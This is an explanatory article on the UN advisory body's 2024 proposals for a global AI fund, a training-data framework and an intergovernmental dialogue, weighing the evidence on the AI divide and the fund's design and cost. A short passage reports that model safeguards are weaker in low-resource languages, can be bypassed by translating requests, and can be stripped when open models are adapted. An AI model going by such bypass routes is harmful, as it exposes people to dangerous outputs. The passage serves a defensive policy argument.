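# The UN expert proposals for a global AI fund, an AI data framework and an intergovernmental dialogue

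## What did the UN's experts propose, and when?

In September 2024 the United Nations (UN) High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (AI), a group of experts advising the Secretary-General, proposed a global AI fund, a global framework for AI training data, and a dialogue among governments on how to govern AI. The fund would pool money and donated computing time for countries that cannot obtain the basics of AI on their own. The data framework would consist of shared definitions, standards and model contracts. The dialogue would bring UN member states together twice a year, with companies and civil society taking part, to compare policies and share news of serious AI incidents. All three proposals are among the seven recommendations in the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

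The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* page lists the report under September 2024. The proposals are sometimes dated May 2026, but this appears to be a mistake, since the page lists nothing under that month. Secretary-General António Guterres raised the fund again in 2026, 17 months after the report proposed it (Guterres, 2026, *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*).

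In UN documents on the subject, the "AI divide" is the gap between countries that can build, adapt and use AI and those that cannot. "Compute" is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and a shortage of it in poorer countries is one of the main reasons the divide persists. "Capacity-building" means helping a country acquire the skills, equipment, data and institutions it needs to use and govern AI.

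### The experts and their mandate

The idea of such a group dates from the Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. Guterres convened the Advisory Body in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Under its terms of reference, he chose the members from nominations by member states and a public call for candidates. The 39 members, including a member secretary, came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister of state for digitalisation, co-chaired the body. Ermert reports in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* that the members came from 33 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

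All 39 experts served in a personal capacity, so the text does not represent the position of any company or government. But the group had ties to the UN. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was a member, and his office housed the small, donor-funded secretariat. Those ties are relevant to the experts' recommendation of a new AI office inside the UN.

Under their terms of reference, the members were to deliver an interim report by the end of 2023 and a final one by the end of August 2024. In between, they held 18 "deep dives", specialist sessions on subjects such as health, children, standards and data, with more than 500 participants (the annex lists 19 sessions). They also received over 250 written submissions from some 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and held more than 40 meetings and briefings with governments, UN agencies and others.

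They also drew on two surveys, one on AI's risks and one on its opportunities. The risk survey reached 348 experts from 68 countries in May 2024. The organisers built the invitation list from their own networks and then from referrals. Half of the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which has 29 of the UN's 193 members. So the survey is a fair guide to the views of people already close to the discussion, but a weaker guide to opinion in the countries the UN's experts were most worried about.

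The Advisory Body added the data framework to its proposals in response to the consultation on its interim report. Respondents complained that the report had too little on how companies obtain training data, keep their sources secret and gain market power from both. Academics among them wanted governments to treat data as a short-term priority.

The proposals have no legal force. They are advice to the Secretary-General and, through him, to governments. In a note at the front, the experts describe the text as a "majority consensus" and add that no member need endorse every point. They do not say there who disagreed, or over what, so readers cannot tell whether the fund, for example, had unanimous support or only a bare majority's.

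### The seven recommendations

1. **A scientific panel**: independent experts, unpaid, who would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with shorter papers in between.
2. **A policy dialogue**: the twice-yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, on the margins of existing UN meetings.
3. **A standards exchange**: a register of definitions and technical standards for measuring AI systems, and a place to debate them and find gaps.
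4. **A capacity development network**: a chain of UN-affiliated centres offering training, compute and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. **A global fund for AI**: cash and in-kind contributions (goods or services, such as computing time, in place of money) to "put a floor under the AI divide".
6. **A global AI data framework**: principles, standards and sharing arrangements for training data.
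7. **An AI office**: a small unit in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six.

The proposals depend on one another. The fund would pay for some of the network's work and could help cover the cost of storing shared data. The panel's findings would be discussed in the dialogue, and the office would handle the paperwork. A government that accepts the dialogue but refuses the fund would have a forum for discussing the AI divide but not the fund meant to narrow it.

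The Advisory Body declined to recommend a new international agency for AI, although its terms of reference had invited detailed recommendations on one. According to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024), Guterres had sought a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Some of those the experts consulted also wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The experts concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They had also heard in consultation that such powers would need treaties first.

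The members wrote that governments might have to consider stronger measures if risks grew more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control, or the use of systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state. The seven recommendations are modest by comparison, and the members chose them partly because the UN could realistically carry them out within a year.

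### Which countries have a say?

The experts' central argument is about representation. They checked which countries had joined each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Two were sets of AI principles from 2019, one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and one by the G20 group of large economies. The other five were the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7 (seven large advanced economies), and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

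Of 193 UN member states, 118 were party to none of the seven. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all of them. The absentees were very unevenly spread:

| UN regional group | Countries party to none | Countries in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 | 29 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 1 | 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 | 76% |
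| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 | 81% |
| African | 48 | 54 | 89% |

The seven countries that joined all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. No other country could have joined all the initiatives, because one was a statement by G7 ministers, so the figure of seven countries means less than it seems to.

The figure of 118 uninvolved countries is more reliable, but it depends on what the experts chose to count. They left out UN instruments: the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The Assembly adopted the first of those resolutions unanimously, so including it would have reduced the number to zero. The experts also excluded purely regional initiatives and did not count a country as involved merely because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union. They disclosed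 these choices in their notes.

News reports overstated what the count shows. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* described the 118 countries as missing from "any conversation", but the count shows only that most countries had no part in the AI agreements that smaller groups of governments had made among themselves.

It also doesn't distinguish between countries that were shut out and countries that never asked to join. Some of the initiatives, including the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention, are open to new members. The Advisory Body acknowledged this but said that openness might not bring countries in quickly or broadly enough, given how fast AI was spreading. It also conceded that selective groups are understandable while governments are still experimenting.

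Part of the argument for including more countries is fairness, since AI affects people whose governments had no hand in the rules. There are also practical reasons. If large parts of the world stand outside an agreement, companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, and incidents that cross borders are harder to handle. The experts also thought that the absence of these countries had skewed the agenda. In a footnote, they named topics that matter to excluded regions and that the major initiatives had neglected, including the governance of training data, access to compute, and capacity-building. All three proposals respond to this exclusion. The dialogue would include the absent countries, and the fund and the data framework take up two subjects those countries would probably have raised.

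That last step is an inference about what governments would have said, and the count doesn't test it. It also doesn't answer the practical objection that a forum of 193 governments will find it harder to agree on anything specific than a club of seven. The experts did not propose that the forum make binding rules.

### Who can act on the advice

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, is the body that matters most. It can create forums and panels, ask the Secretary-General for reports and approve the UN's budget. Its resolutions are binding within the UN but are only recommendations to governments. A resolution can therefore create a dialogue, but it cannot oblige a country to follow a data standard or pay into a voluntary fund.

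The Secretary-General can convene experts, draft options and publicly support proposals. Guterres immediately said that he "fully" supported the recommendations, according to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*. That support was partly personal, and he is now leaving office after a decade. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, say the change comes at a critical moment for AI governance. The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, carries out what the Assembly decides and the Secretary-General directs. The experts suggested that the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws and conventions on trade, might start the process for the data framework.

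### What governments took up in the Global Digital Compact

The experts released their report on 19 September 2024, the date of the UN story carried in Global Issues' *‘Irrefutable’ need for global regulation of AI* (2024). Three days later, member states adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is a set of political commitments not backed by a treaty. Ermert noted that negotiators were still arguing over the text on the night the report came out. The final report can hardly have shaped the Compact much on its own that late in the talks. The experts' interim report and their briefings to governments during 2024 are more likely to have influenced it.

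Of the three proposals, the dialogue fared best. Governments committed themselves in the Compact to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN, open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", on the margins of existing UN meetings. This was close to what the experts had proposed, and a commitment by governments carries more weight than a recommendation by 39 individuals. However, governments dropped the proposal to meet twice a year and left the working arrangements to later negotiation. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of August 2025, set those arrangements. The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Inter Press Service's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

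Governments were much more guarded about money. Ermert, working from the last published draft, counted the fund among the ideas that negotiators had accepted. But in the adopted text, governments only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, taking into account the experts' recommendation of a fund. That wording weakens the proposal. "Voluntary" rules out compulsory contributions, though the experts had not sought any, and "options" makes the fund one candidate among several and leaves governments free to choose none. The Secretary-General's paper on those options followed in July 2025.

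The experts made four recommendations besides the fund, the data framework and the dialogue. Governments adopted the scientific panel almost as proposed, and Guterres announced its 40 members in February 2026. They reduced the standards exchange to an appeal for standards bodies to work together. They pointed to existing mechanisms instead of creating a new capacity development network. They also asked for a proposal to build on the technology envoy's office rather than a dedicated AI office, and the resulting UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies handles other digital matters as well as AI.

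The Compact does not include the global AI data framework. In its chapter on data governance, governments instead asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on the subject. The group's remit covers data of every kind, including how data move across borders, so it is wider than the experts' proposal in that respect but considerably weaker on AI. The experts had wanted common standards on where training data come from and how developers may use them, along with working mechanisms for sharing data. The working group is to hold a dialogue and suggest principles and next steps. Governments encouraged it to report to the General Assembly no later than the session that opened in September 2026.

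## How unequal is access to AI, and does that call for a public fund?

The Advisory Body began its case for a fund by stating that, in 2024, none of the world's top 100 computing clusters "capable of training large AI models" was in a developing country. Only one African country appeared in the top 300.

The figure is imperfect evidence of unequal access to AI. The experts took it from a public ranking of supercomputers, and they conceded in a footnote that most such machines have no graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train modern AI. Most of the top 100 were therefore of limited use for advanced AI, whichever country they were in. The claim probably also depends on not counting China as a developing country, because a newer count ranks China second in the world for AI compute.

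Guterres reported in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) that 59% of member states had no national AI strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, the share was 84%. Both numbers come from an index that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI maintains. Having a strategy doesn't mean a government is acting on it, and Guterres noted that many countries with one still had no clear plan for carrying it out.

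### Newer figures

Better numbers arrived in July 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the 40 experts who assess evidence on AI for the UN, published its *Preliminary Report*. Two of its counts for 2025 show where AI development takes place:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
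| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The compute count covers public and private clusters built for AI, so it is a better guide than the supercomputer ranking, but it leaves out clusters that their owners have kept secret. It also records where the machines are, not who uses them, and a developer in Nairobi can rent time on a machine in Virginia. The model count depends on what its compilers considered notable, and a small model that works well in one African language might not qualify.

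A bigger limitation for the argument about a fund is that both rows compare two countries with everyone else, so the last column groups Germany and Japan with Chad. The numbers show that very few places build advanced AI, but they are little help in judging how far a poor country is from being able to use it.

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the Scientific Panel found that developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of them. It also cited an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations needed for AI systems to include them properly. So for hundreds of languages, the obstacle is probably a lack of funding.

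About half of the leading health data sets trace back to a dozen organisations, ten of which are in North America, according to a count that the Advisory Body cited.

Skills are harder to measure, and much of the evidence is opinion. In an August 2024 survey on AI's opportunities, the Advisory Body asked around 70 experts to rate 13 barriers facing lower-income countries on a scale from 1 to 5. Poor technological and communications infrastructure came first (4.46), followed by lack of compute (4.44), difficulty in training people to develop new models (4.38) and the loss of trained people to other countries (4.37). Lack of access to existing models came eighth (3.93). The exact order shouldn't carry much weight, because even the lowest-rated barrier scored 3.71, which suggests the respondents thought nearly all of them were important.

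The Panel reported that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, which is consistent with the older Stanford figures. Its figure of 118 countries outside major discussions of AI governance repeats the Advisory Body's 2024 count. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had already repeated that count in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*.

Many people lack the basics needed to use AI. More than 2 billion people, almost a third of humanity, are offline, according to a UN estimate in the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*. Fortune (2025), citing a UN study of Asia and the Pacific, reported that Afghanistan, Myanmar and the Maldives lack the skills and reliable power to use AI. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Lacina Koné, head of the African digital alliance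 Smart Africa, describes the AI divide as fundamentally an extension of the broadband divide.

If Koné is right, the first money should go to power lines and internet cables, and a special fund for AI looks premature. The Scientific Panel disagrees that connectivity is the whole problem, because even in advanced economies, which have excellent connections, most governments lack the technical staff to follow rapid changes in AI. For the poorest countries, though, Koné's order of priorities seems right. The Advisory Body itself wrote that low- and lower-middle-income countries cannot build AI capacity without reliable electricity and internet access.

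Measurements are also scarcest in the places a fund would mainly support. The Panel found that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and economists have mainly studied large firms and formal jobs.

### From a divide to a fund

A divide doesn't by itself justify a fund. The Advisory Body's argument has four steps, although its members did not number them:

1. Some countries lack the means to obtain the basics of AI.
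2. Markets will not supply those basics.
3. The lack harms people in other countries as well.
4. A pooled international fund is the right remedy.

The experts appealed to fairness, and a donor who thinks fairness is reason enough to help doesn't need the claim about harm to others. But contributions to the fund would be voluntary, and a government with many other demands on its aid budget will probably want to know what it gets in return.

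The claim about means is the easiest to accept, provided that "the basics" are defined modestly. The Secretary-General's paper defines minimum AI capacity as some compute, data and skills, plus the ability to reuse models that others have trained. Countries in the least equipped of its five tiers plainly fall short of that, with unreliable connections, unstable power, few usable data sets and hardly any expertise in government or business. Guterres told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that without investment many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

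The Advisory Body aimed to give everyone a minimum level of access to AI, which is compatible with a large and growing gap at the top. Almost no country could train a leading model, and the Advisory Body said it would be unrealistic to promise poor countries hardware that even the richest struggle to get. The shares of frontier compute therefore have little bearing on the case for a fund.

### Will cheap and downloadable models close the gap?

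Markets already provide a good deal of access to AI. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Scientific Panel, although adoption in the global South lags far behind. Most developers everywhere rent compute from cloud companies instead of buying machines.

Developers can also download capable models when the companies that trained them publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and adapt the model. Guterres's paper recommends shared models as a way for local innovators to save time and money. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, note that developers need less compute over time to reach any given level of ability, even as the most advanced models use exponentially more. A task that is too expensive for a health ministry today may therefore run on a modest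 server in a few years.

Downloadable models also give a poor country independence. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the producer cannot cut off access, as the Panel points out. A donor can stop providing cloud time, so in this respect a free model may be better than aid.

The gap in access to any particular capability may well narrow without a fund, so the case for public money has to rest on what free models and commercial services do not provide.

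Using an AI model takes money for the chips and electricity to run it and for the people to adapt it. Guterres's paper explains that in the least equipped countries, the risk-adjusted return on such investments is often too low to attract enough private capital. UNCTAD adds that technology companies may want good relations with governments in large markets but have less need of them in small ones. Corporate pledges fit that pattern. Velasco and colleagues list, among other pledges, $1.7 billion from Microsoft for Indonesia and $1.3 billion for Mexico, both large middle-income economies, compared with $37 million from Google for AI across all of Africa.

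Renting is also an expensive way to train a model from scratch. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that spent $70 million on one three-month training run. Buying the chips would have cost many times less, but only a firm with capital can buy them.

The other omission is language, which can make the same model much more useful to one person than to another. The Irish Examiner describes a case from the Scientific Panel's report in which a machine translation from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, confused smallpox with syphilis and gonorrhoea with diabetes. It also replaced "antibiotics" with "insecticides" in "you have been given intravenous antibiotics". One example can't show how often such mistakes happen, but the Panel still found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages in its November 2026 brief on capacity-building, which the UN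 Innovation Network (UNIN) summarised in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

Safety protections are also weaker in languages with little machine-readable text. The Scientific Panel says models produce unsafe outputs more readily in these languages than in English, and its November brief found that users can bypass the protections more easily in some of them. Developers also tend to design safeguards around the kinds of misuse they know. The Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language, which an English-language filter may well miss.

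Downloadable models don't solve this, and they can make it worse. A local team can usefully adapt one to its own language, but adapting a model can also weaken or remove its safeguards, intentionally or not, and the original producer can't see this or intervene.

This is a good reply to the claim that cheap models are enough, but it mainly supports spending on data sets and tests. Companies have little commercial reason to collect medical text in a language with few paying customers, or to test their models with its speakers. Once somebody has paid for a data set or a test, however, every developer can use it. That is a standard argument for public funding, and the Advisory Body included such data sets among its examples of what a fund might buy. The argument is much weaker for buying general-purpose models or renting ordinary computing time, where prices are falling anyway.

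Governments could also address the language problem without public money, by requiring companies to test models in the main languages of each country where they sell them. A large country could probably enforce such a rule, but companies may respond to a small country's rule by not offering their products there.

### Does the lack harm other countries?

The Advisory Body argued that rich countries would gain from helping. They would have a broader digital economy to trade with and more skilled people and data to draw on, and good AI governance practices would spread. It also hoped that working together on capacity would ease geopolitical rivalry. In July 2026, Guterres warned of wider divides in income, opportunity and security if nothing is done, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

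These claims are plausible but mostly predictions. How much poor countries lose by missing out depends on how much AI would do for them, and the experts whom the Advisory Body surveyed in August 2024 doubted that it would do much soon. Only 21% thought it likely that AI would have a major positive impact on the UN's development goals in lower-income countries within three years, compared with 46% for richer countries. About 40% thought such an impact in lower-income countries was at least ten years away.

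That survey is more than two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. More than half of the respondents cited missing infrastructure, skills and policy as important reasons why poorer countries would find it harder to benefit from AI. A fund could supply some of what is missing, so the respondents' pessimism does not clearly count against one.

The evidence for a shared interest in safety is firmer. If a model is poorly protected in one language, a person in any country can get dangerous answers by translating a request into that language. Criminals can also operate from, or target, places where nobody is equipped to notice them. One country's lack of capacity therefore does affect others. This is an argument for testing and security, but it has little bearing on whether a farmer in Malawi has an AI adviser.

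### How good is the comparison with climate change?

The Advisory Body supported its appeal to common interest by comparing AI to climate change. In both cases, the experts thought, the costs of dealing with the problem fall unevenly, and poorer countries need outside help to join a global effort. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton and a member of the Advisory Body, told The Guardian that without early action on something like a global AI fund, rich countries would again "race ahead" while the global South lacked the capacity to respond (quoted in PetaPixel's *United Nations Wants AI to be Handled With Same Urgency*, 2024).

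Hall's point, which is mainly about timing, is reasonable because skills and institutions take years to build, so a country that starts late stays behind for a long time. But costs are falling, so a government that waits can often buy the same capability for less. This suggests funding people and institutions early and waiting longer to buy hardware.

The climate analogy is weaker as an argument about who owes what. Rich countries' emissions helped to cause the damage that poorer countries now suffer, so those countries have a claim to compensation as well as to charity. A country without AI has mostly missed a benefit, though there are exceptions. UNCTAD points out that workers in the global South moderate content for AI companies and that the region supplies minerals for the hardware, often with harm to workers and the environment. But those harms are reasons for better pay and rules at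 least as much as for a computing fund.

The benefits of AI aid also spread less widely than those of climate aid. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so a donor that pays for a cleaner power station abroad protects its own citizens too. But most of the gains from an AI tool for nurses stay in the country where the nurses work. Funding such a tool may be an excellent use of aid, but a donor can't justify it by self-interest in the same way.

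The best parallel for an AI fund is climate adaptation, which helps countries cope with damage they can't prevent. Poor countries have almost no influence over how companies build advanced AI, yet they are exposed to its misuse. The Scientific Panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable because it has less capacity to limit the damage. The comparison supports paying for safety institutes, technical staff for regulators and tests in local languages, but it gives no reason to buy more GPUs.

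### Is a fund the right remedy?

In its final report, the Advisory Body cautioned that "the answer may not always be more compute." Existing supercomputers can sit idle or go out of date quickly, and better ways of sharing them might achieve more than buying new ones. The body also said that compute is of no value without talent and data. Shared computing is first on its list of uses for the fund, but critics who treat the fund as a plan to ship chips to poor countries are attacking something the body did not propose.

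The Scientific Panel finds that access to AI doesn't bring much benefit on its own. It says that once people have access to a technology, organisations still have to adopt it by changing how they work, and it then has to spread before an economy gains. Any of these stages can fail. For example, factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

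The Panel's best example of success is an eye-screening programme in India. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people there for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and thousands of patients at risk have kept their sight. The programme worked with an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. Without clinics, the same software could have detected the disease but not treated it. Software alone is not enough in schools either, where teachers who don't use AI most often say they lack the knowledge and skills.

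A fund could pay for training and some of the organisational work, but it can't create a health service. If its managers judged success by hours of computing delivered or certificates issued, they could report excellent results without any benefit to patients or pupils. According to UNIN, the Panel's November brief similarly notes that counts of compute, models and people trained leave out expertise, relevant data, and the institutions that evaluate and govern AI. The brief also found that countries don't need to build frontier models, and that tools designed for a single task have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Such tools are usually much cheaper to develop than a general-purpose model, so a modest fund is more useful than the headline figures on compute suggest.

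It makes sense for countries to pay for some of this jointly, because several may share a language and nearly all could use the same testing tools. The Scientific Panel expects that coalitions may have to pool data, money, compute, energy and talent, and it says the proposed fund "may help". That is weak support, but a stronger endorsement was unlikely because the Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

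UNCTAD suggests other remedies, including a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It also suggests a hub for technical assistance, similar to one the UN runs for climate technology, and better links between existing collections of open-source tools. All of these would need money, which a fund could provide, so they would not necessarily compete with it.

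Other critics think a fund is too limited. The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published by the University of Oxford's AI governance researchers, combines capacity-building with technology transfer, redistribution of AI's economic gains and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects that the UN treats exclusion as the problem and leaves control over compute, data and talent unchanged. He has a point about control, because a country that receives donated computing time from an American or Chinese company still depends on that company. But a voluntary fund cannot change who owns the industry, and a country with trained staff and its own data is at least in a better position to bargain.

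There is very little evidence on whether a fund of this kind would work. Velasco and colleagues compared nine international funds for health, climate, infrastructure and technology, and found no published research on which kinds of financing build AI capacity in low-income countries. They present their recommendations as hypotheses. Until someone tests them, it makes sense to start with language data, local testing and staff, where the case for public money is strongest, and to buy hardware only for projects that have people ready to use it.

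## How would the global fund for AI work?

The fund has two proposed designs. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI outlined one in its fifth recommendation, in September 2024. Guterres developed the other in the United Nations financing paper of July 2025, which governments had requested in the Global Digital Compact. Both rely on voluntary contributions, but they differ on who would make decisions and how to handle gifts from companies.

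Neither fund exists yet. In July 2026, Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to establish one, according to L'Orient Today. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that he also planned to present recommendations for it soon, so the details may still change.

### What would it pay for?

The Advisory Body listed five uses for the money:

- shared computing for developers who want to train models or fine-tune them (train an existing model further on their own data)
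- "sandboxes", where developers can try out a model safely, and tools for testing it
- governance and safety tools that any country could use
- data sets, and research into combining them with models for development projects
- a library of AI models and curated data

The experts had small and medium-sized models in mind, such as one that trains farmers in their own language. Developers would take turns on the shared machines and pay a reasonable fee towards the running costs. The fund might also supply a standard set of safety and security tests, so that a small team wouldn't have to build its own.

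In the United Nations paper, Guterres shifted the emphasis from shared facilities to national ones. The fund would aim for minimum AI capacity in every country, including compute, data, skills, models, a national AI strategy and some part in international cooperation. A country starting from almost nothing would set up a national AI centre to manage its equipment, work out what different sectors need and lead training. It would keep a small amount of computing at home and rent the rest from cloud providers. Guterres expects this to be enough for officials to try out AI in public services and for regulators to write better-informed rules. He also hopes it would give trained people more reason to stay.

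A national centre is closer to its users, and the government controls it. But under national grants, no government has much reason to pay for a data set in a language its neighbours also speak. The Advisory Body's list covers shared data sets directly, while Guterres left them mainly to a separate mechanism for in-kind contributions.

Guterres also expects the minimum to be roughly similar in size across countries at first. That is plausible for a first strategy and a first small computing cluster, but much less so for skills, because Ethiopia has more than 130 million people and Tuvalu has about 10,000.

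### Which countries would qualify?

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity in the United Nations paper, and matched them to the kinds of finance they can realistically attract:

| Tier | Typical situation | Main sources of finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | No strategy, or one without a plan; unreliable power and internet; very few experts | Domestic budgets, aid, philanthropy |
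| 1: AI experimenters | Often a strategy; basic computing in universities or government; pilots in health, education and farming | Mostly the same |
| 2: AI ready | Mid-sized computing facilities; new start-ups; uneven data rules | A mix of philanthropy, development-bank loans and public-private partnerships |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use of AI; stable power; a skilled workforce | A similar mix |
| 4: AI developers | Home-grown large models and advanced research | Private investors and lenders |

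The fund would start with tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. Guterres expects most recipients to be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states, three overlapping UN categories with 92 members in total. He found that recent funding announcements would not necessarily reach the 48 members outside Africa, even if a proposed African fund covered that whole continent. This is a reasonable argument for a global fund over a set of regional ones.

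The tiers are loose descriptions with no numerical thresholds. Guterres did not say which countries belong in which tier or who would decide. A country near a boundary could gain or lose a grant depending on its placement, so arguments are likely. A single ranking also fits some countries badly, such as one with good public data but frequent power cuts. Velasco and colleagues avoid this problem by assessing data, algorithms and compute separately.

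It is also unclear who inside a country could receive the money. The Advisory Body wanted to help individual developers, researchers and social entrepreneurs, partly through a network of training centres. It found that existing UN funds have little expertise in AI and do not always pay anyone outside the UN system. But Guterres modelled his fund on the UN's multi-partner trust funds, which pool money from several donors and usually pass it to UN agencies that do the work or pay others to do it. Unless the fund has different rules, a university in a tier 0 country might have to wait for a UN agency to take up its project.

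### From contribution to evaluation

Guterres did not set out the procedure as a sequence, but the parts of his design suggest this order:

1. A government or foundation contributes money, and an administrative agent (an organisation that does the fund's banking and accounts) holds it.
2. A country submits a proposal with goals, activities and a budget.
3. An independent technical panel assesses the proposal.
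4. A steering committee decides whether to fund it, with input from an advisory group.
5. The agent pays the grant, either on a fixed schedule or in instalments as the country meets agreed targets.
6. Evaluators follow the project while it runs, and the fund publishes a yearly report on its results.

Guterres took the idea of paying by results from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. This approach reassures donors, but a country with no equipment and few experts may need money before it can reach its first target. Velasco and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which the first instalment would cover about 12 months of basic work while the country also measures its starting point. A review would then adjust the targets and release more money according to progress.

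Under the United Nations design, the yearly report would assess how a country's AI capability and use had changed and how those changes had affected its development, which is more ambitious than counting courses and computers. Two to four years is a short time for such effects to show up in health or incomes, so the early reports will probably have to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether a clinic still uses a tool after the pilot ends.

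The plans for financial reporting are weaker. Guterres wanted the fund to publish its contributions and decisions but report its finances only as totals. The public might learn that Malawi had received a grant for computing but never find out what Malawi paid per hour. Computing prices change quickly, and a buyer with few experts can easily agree to a bad contract. Velasco and colleagues would require the fund to publish contracts within 72 hours, use competitive bidding and audit prices.

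### Who would control the money?

The Advisory Body wanted the fund to have an "independent governance structure". Its board would have members from five groups: governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. Scientists would advise the board, possibly through the proposed scientific panel, and the fund would be able to monitor results itself. The experts did not say how many seats each group would get, who would appoint the members or how they would vote.

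Guterres put a steering committee in charge instead. Its members would be donors, relevant UN bodies and other stakeholders, including representatives of the beneficiaries. Smaller donors and civil society would contribute through an advisory group. Civil society would therefore be guaranteed only an advisory role rather than a seat on the board, although it might still join the committee as one of the "other stakeholders".

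Companies also lose their guaranteed seat, but a company that gave money would be a donor, and donors sit on the steering committee. Guterres wanted to avoid an "undue preponderance of commercial interests", but he wrote this about the advisory group. The current wording does not clearly limit how many votes companies could hold on the steering committee.

The 2024 version would be more independent of the UN. In the 2025 version, UN bodies would help choose projects that UN agencies might then carry out, which is a conflict of interest unless the agency concerned stays out of the decision. But the 2025 version would be quicker to set up, because the UN already has the legal forms and accounting systems for a trust fund. Guterres also left other arrangements open. He suggested that development banks could help govern and run the fund, and in a case study of the AIDS fund he suggested a board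 with balanced representation, which is closer to what the Advisory Body had in mind.

Neither version would be very independent of its donors. Contributions are voluntary, so a government that dislikes the fund's choices can stop paying. Voting rules can still prevent one large donor from controlling the fund. Velasco and colleagues recommend that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, and they would let a scientific council veto some proposals. In Guterres's design, investment decisions would be "subject to" the independent technical panels, but he did not say whether the steering committee could overrule the panels. If it could, the panels would give little protection in a dispute with a major donor.

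### How far would $3 billion go?

The Advisory Body described "a relatively modest fund" but proposed no budget. In the United Nations paper, Guterres proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which would help "a cohort of countries" move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. By February 2026 he was asking for $3 billion, UN India reports.

If the fund divided $3 billion equally among all 92 vulnerable states for four years, each would get about $8 million a year. But Guterres planned for a smaller group. He did not say how many countries it would include, and the sums depend heavily on the answer:

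| Countries in the cohort | Each year from $1 billion | Each year from $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $12.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 40 | $6.3 million | $18.8 million |
| 92 | $2.7 million | $8.2 million |

These figures assume a four-year fund with equal shares and no administrative costs. Over two years, the yearly amounts would double.

Eight million dollars a year is a useful sum for a national AI centre. According to Velasco and colleagues, Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced a slightly smaller pledge, $7.5 million in total, for a centre that will develop AI for health, farming and education. But $8 million a year is too little to train a large model, since a $70 million training run like the one the Advisory Body described would take more than eight years of the same share.

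GPU rental prices vary between providers and change often, but at an assumed $3 an hour each, 100 high-end GPUs running all year would cost about $2.6 million. That many GPUs can run good downloadable models for ministries and universities and adapt them to local languages. Fifty specialists at $40,000 each would cost another $2 million, leaving about $3.5 million for data, internet connections and training courses. If the fund raised only $1 billion and still spread it over all 92 states, the GPUs alone would take up nearly all of a country's share.

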